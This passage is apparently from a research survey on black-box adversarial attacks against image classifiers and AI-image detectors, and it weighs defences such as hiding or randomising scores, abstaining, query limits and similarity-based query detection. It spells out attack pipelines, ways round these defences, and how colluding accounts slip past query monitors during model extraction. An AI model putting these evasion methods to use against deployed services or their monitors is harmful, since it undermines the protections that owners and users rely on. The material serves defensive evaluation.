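1. Send images to the detector and record its replies.
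2. Train a small network to predict these replies from CLIP's representation of each image.
3. Run projected gradient descent through CLIP and this network, with a budget of 8/255.
4. Test the finished images on the detector.

The table shows how often the detector gave the wrong answer that the attacker wanted.

| What the detector returns | Linear classifier | Two-layer classifier | Ready-made detector |
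|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One score | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| One score, rounded to 256 levels | 92% | 97% | Not tested |
| The most likely label | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| A verdict or "unsure" | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Hiding the scores did little to stop the attack. With only yes-or-no verdicts, it succeeded completely against the linear classifier, even when the attacker had just 128 replies for training and another 128 for checking the trained network. The attack did worse with a single score, although the score reveals the verdict to anyone who knows the threshold. The difference must therefore come from the attack method or the way the study counted successes, not from the information in the replies.

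Yao also proves that a good enough copy makes a black-box attack almost as strong as a white-box one. Suppose the copy's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the detector's on every image the attacker may produce. The copy may score the best image $\varepsilon$ too low and the attacker's choice $\varepsilon$ too high, so the attacker loses at most $2\varepsilon$, plus whatever the search on the copy misses. The theorem doesn't explain the attack's success with yes-or-no verdicts, because the copy's score was then off by about 0.7 or more on 5% of test images, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too much for the theorem to guarantee anything. Apparently the copy only had to show which way to change an image.

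Knowing that the detectors used CLIP probably helped the attacker a lot. Yao also collected 9,000 scores from a ResNet-18 detector, which doesn't use CLIP, and attacked it using a CLIP-based copy. The attack made 45 of 117 fakes pass as photographs, but none of 122 photographs pass as fakes. Hiding scores should therefore help more when the attacker knows less about the rest of the model. The counting argument for query attacks supports this, since short replies protect a model only if no fixed attack works on many of the plausible targets.

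### Abstaining near the boundary

Letting a detector answer "unsure" mainly makes the attacker's goal harder, because an image that barely crosses the decision boundary no longer gets the wanted verdict. It doesn't reduce what a reply can reveal, since the detector now has three possible replies instead of two. Poor copying can't fully explain the low success rates against such a detector. By Yao's measure, the attacker's copies were just as inaccurate when the detector returned its most likely label, yet those attacks usually succeeded.

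Abstaining hurts honest users whose images get no verdict. Yao doesn't report how often the detectors abstained on unaltered images, and a detector that always abstained would also have an attack success rate of zero. An attacker can treat "unsure" as a failure and search for images that the detector accepts outright. Against the ready-made detector, the success rate rose from 3% with 256 replies to 9% with 4,500.

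### Distorting the scores

An owner can keep returning scores but alter them to mislead an attacker's search. One such defence, the linear version of AAA, reverses small changes in the score, so a step that helps the attack appears to hurt it. An attacker who knows this can look for steps that appear to hurt the attack.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) presents a defence that misleads searches in both directions by changing the margin between the highest score and the runner-up. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals, and each interval into thin strips that alternate between two rules. In a simplified example with an interval from 0 to 10, a true margin of $L$ becomes $3+0.7L$ in one strip and $3-0.3L$ in the next.

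| True margin | Rule | Margin the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | $3+0.7L$ | 6.43 |
| 4.7 | $3-0.3L$ | 1.59 |
| 4.5 | $3+0.7L$ | 6.15 |
| 4.3 | $3-0.3L$ | 1.71 |
| 2.3 | $3-0.3L$ | 2.31 |

An attacker who lowers the margin from 4.9 to 4.7 sees a large improvement. Every smaller margin in the interval then looks worse than 1.59, so an ordinary search gets stuck unless a single change is large enough to leave the interval. Reversing the search doesn't help much, because the first rule then misleads the reversed search.

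Fu and his co-authors tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images that the target had classified correctly. They used Square Attack, limited to a perturbation of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, in its ordinary form and in three versions adapted to defences. The table gives the remaining accuracy of a WideResNet-50.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Most effective of the four versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
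| Random noise added to the input | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear version | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, wave-shaped version | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The last figure probably overstates the protection. The version of the attack that did best against Dashed Line Defense sometimes accepts changes that look worse. It is weak, leaving even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy, but the defence hardly affects it. A better-designed attack might do more damage.

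In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026), the service computes the true gradient of the attacker's loss for each query, then adjusts the returned probabilities so that they seem to come from a different gradient. With a limit of 1,000 queries, this defense reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 97.9% to 33.8% on an ImageNet vision transformer.

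The paper also tested two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. The better one succeeded 30.1% of the time, less than the ordinary attack's 33.8%, so these adaptations did not really test the defence. The comparable figures were 36.2% for a defence that randomises scores and 40.5% for AAA.

Both new defences keep the predicted label, so accuracy doesn't fall, but they make the scores less useful. Dashed Line Defense can change the margin by up to 6 with its standard settings. If the scores are logits, a margin of 6 means odds of about 400 to 1 between the top two labels. Gradient confusion changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points from some labels to others. It also makes each answer take about 15% longer to compute.

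Distorting a model's scores leaves its labels unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores and run a decision-based attack. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no effect on such attacks. ADBA, for example, uses only labels and almost always succeeded against an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same budget. Distorting scores therefore can't protect a model much better than removing them would.

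### Adding randomness

*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by the same random number before turning them into probabilities. The labels keep the same order, but the confidence varies from one query to the next. With two labels whose logits differ by 1, the true confidence in the top label is 73%. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 62%, and multiplying by 10 gives more than 99.99%. An attacker can't tell whether a drop in confidence comes from its change to the image or from a smaller multiplier.

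Random scaling reduced Square Attack's success rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 100% to 59.6% with multipliers between 0.5 and 10, and to 48.5% with multipliers up to 1,000. Accuracy didn't change, whereas defences that add noise to the input, the output or the model's internal features reduced it by up to four percentage points. However, random scaling makes the confidence scores less reliable. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

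An attacker can send the same image several times and average the scores. The average of $k$ independent replies has $1/k$ the variance of a single reply, so halving the typical error takes four times as many queries. The table shows how averaging affected Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

| Defence | One query per image | Ten queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Light noise on the input | 56.8% | 82.7% |
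| Noise on the output | 56.5% | 69.9% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% |

Averaging is least effective against the widest range, but mostly because that range hides the scores. In the example with two labels, about 99% of multipliers in this range give the top label more than 99.99% confidence, so the attacker learns little more than they would from the label alone.

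Averaging also uses up queries, so randomness and query limits reinforce each other. *CREDIT (2026)*, a study of model copying, points out that an attacker with a fixed number of queries can test fewer inputs if they repeat each one. *ADS-C (2026)* notes that with a fixed distortion, repeated queries return the same answer, so averaging them reveals nothing new, but any errors the defence introduces also affect the same honest inputs every time.

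### Limiting queries

A query limit restricts how many replies an attacker can collect. It works best against decision-based attacks with small perturbation budgets. HopSkipJump, for example, needed a far larger change to the image after 1,000 queries than after 20,000.

Attacks that need fewer queries are much harder to stop with a query limit. Square Attack often succeeds against ordinary classifiers within a hundred queries, and the best hybrid attacks within a handful. A limit low enough to block them would also block a customer who wants to label a hundred photographs. A limit on the number of similar images would affect fewer honest users, but the service would have to recognise which images are similar.

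### Detecting sequences of similar queries

Query attacks, especially decision-based ones, send many slightly different versions of one image. A detector can compare each new image with earlier ones and raise an alarm when too many are alike. But honest users also send similar images. A security camera, for example, may produce thousands of nearly identical pictures.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check. After grouping similar images, the detector runs a statistical test of whether the scores in each group depend on earlier scores. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the model's confidence in the original label tends to drift over time. Camera pictures show no such trend.

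The researchers compared their detector with Blacklight, an earlier one that uses only similarity. They tested both detectors on four kinds of sequences, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 images per sequence. The table shows how many ImageNet sequences each detector flagged.

| Sequence | Blacklight, standard settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
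| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One image with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera pictures | 96 | 0 | 0 |

There were no false alarms in 300 honest sequences, but the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million sequences. In a longer mixed stream of ImageNet queries, the new detector's false-positive rate was 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight with its standard settings.

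The new detector needed about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet, early enough to interrupt most decision-based attacks. But Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries against an ordinary ResNet-50, so it would often have finished before the detector identified it. The second check also needs at least 15 similar images, more than the best hybrid attacks usually send.

Researchers have evaded several earlier detectors, including Blacklight. Using one published evasion method, two decision-based attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images against Blacklight, but on none against the new detector's similarity check. The test used only 20 images, and the evasion method is older than the new detector.

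An attacker may also spread queries over several accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied attackers trying to copy a language model this way, by adding 50 colluding accounts to records of real chatbot use. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost nothing. In 17 weeks of data set aside for a final test, the best group monitor caught every simple campaign, with false alarms in about 2% of tests.

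That monitor also raised an alarm in every week when ten accounts were honestly testing the model on a set of mathematics questions. The colluders made up at least 14% of the monitored accounts. When their share was 2.5% or less, which is more realistic for a large service, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable. Adversarial images may be easier to link because they resemble one another more closely than questions on the same topic do.

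*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that judging a user's most suspicious prompts together improved detection of language model misuse, but adaptive users could still cause many more false alarms.

### The objection that secrecy isn't robustness

Withholding scores or blocking accounts doesn't correct the model's mistakes. An attacker can still use a surrogate to find an input that fools the model, without querying the model at all. Resistance to query attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to transfer attacks. The ballot classifier that withstood five query attacks in print still misread some bubbles made for other classifiers.

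Yao proves a related limit for image detectors. If an attacker can edit AI-generated images until, as a group, they are statistically indistinguishable from real photographs, then no detector that sees only the image can separate the two, whatever its owner reveals or keeps secret. Yao's experiments don't show how close edited images come to this limit in practice.

The objection also draws on a principle from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, because its owner can easily change it. The linear version of AAA doesn't meet this standard, since knowing its rule is enough to defeat it. *Random Logit Scaling* comes closer, because its tests assume that the attacker knows the design but not the random multiplier used for each reply.

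A model's weights work poorly as a secret key because replacing them is expensive and a new version may keep many of the old weaknesses. Surrogate models may share those weaknesses too.

### Why cost and risk still matter

An owner can make a deployed service safer without making it unbreakable. If the owner removes all useful feedback, an attacker whose transferred input works 25% of the time can't refine it or find out in advance whether it will work. A 75% chance of being caught may deter Katzir and Elovici's airport traveller, but a spammer who loses nothing when a message fails will send more.

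Detection can also make attacks more expensive. If a service bans an account after 45 similar queries, an attack that needs 700 queries uses up about 15 accounts per image. Whether this matters depends on the price of an account. Khilar cites Anthropic's report of an operation to copy its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so the price is evidently low for some attackers.

Attackers who avoid detection can also gain less from the attack. In Khilar's tests, campaigns that escaped every monitor improved the attacker's own model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. The tests concerned copying and used only one small model and one mathematics benchmark, but an attacker who has to make image queries less alike to avoid detection may face a similar trade-off.

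None of this protects a model that runs on the attacker's own machine, where the owner can't see or limit the queries.

### Which measures limit which attacks

| Measure | Transfer | Score-based | Decision-based | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return only labels | No effect | Blocks it, but the attacker can switch to labels | No effect | Blocks only versions that need scores |
| Distort scores but keep labels | No effect | Fewer successes | No effect | May hinder versions that need scores |
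| Randomise scores but keep labels | No effect | Fewer successes, though averaging restores some | No effect | May hinder versions that need scores |
| Abstain near the boundary | May stop inputs that barely cross it | Requires a more convincing final input | Requires a more convincing final input | Large reduction in Yao's tests |
| Limit queries | No effect | Weak unless the limit is very low | Strong for small perturbation budgets | Weak if the surrogates are good |
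| Detect similar queries | No effect | Often too late | Strong unless the attacker evades it | Weak if the surrogates are good |
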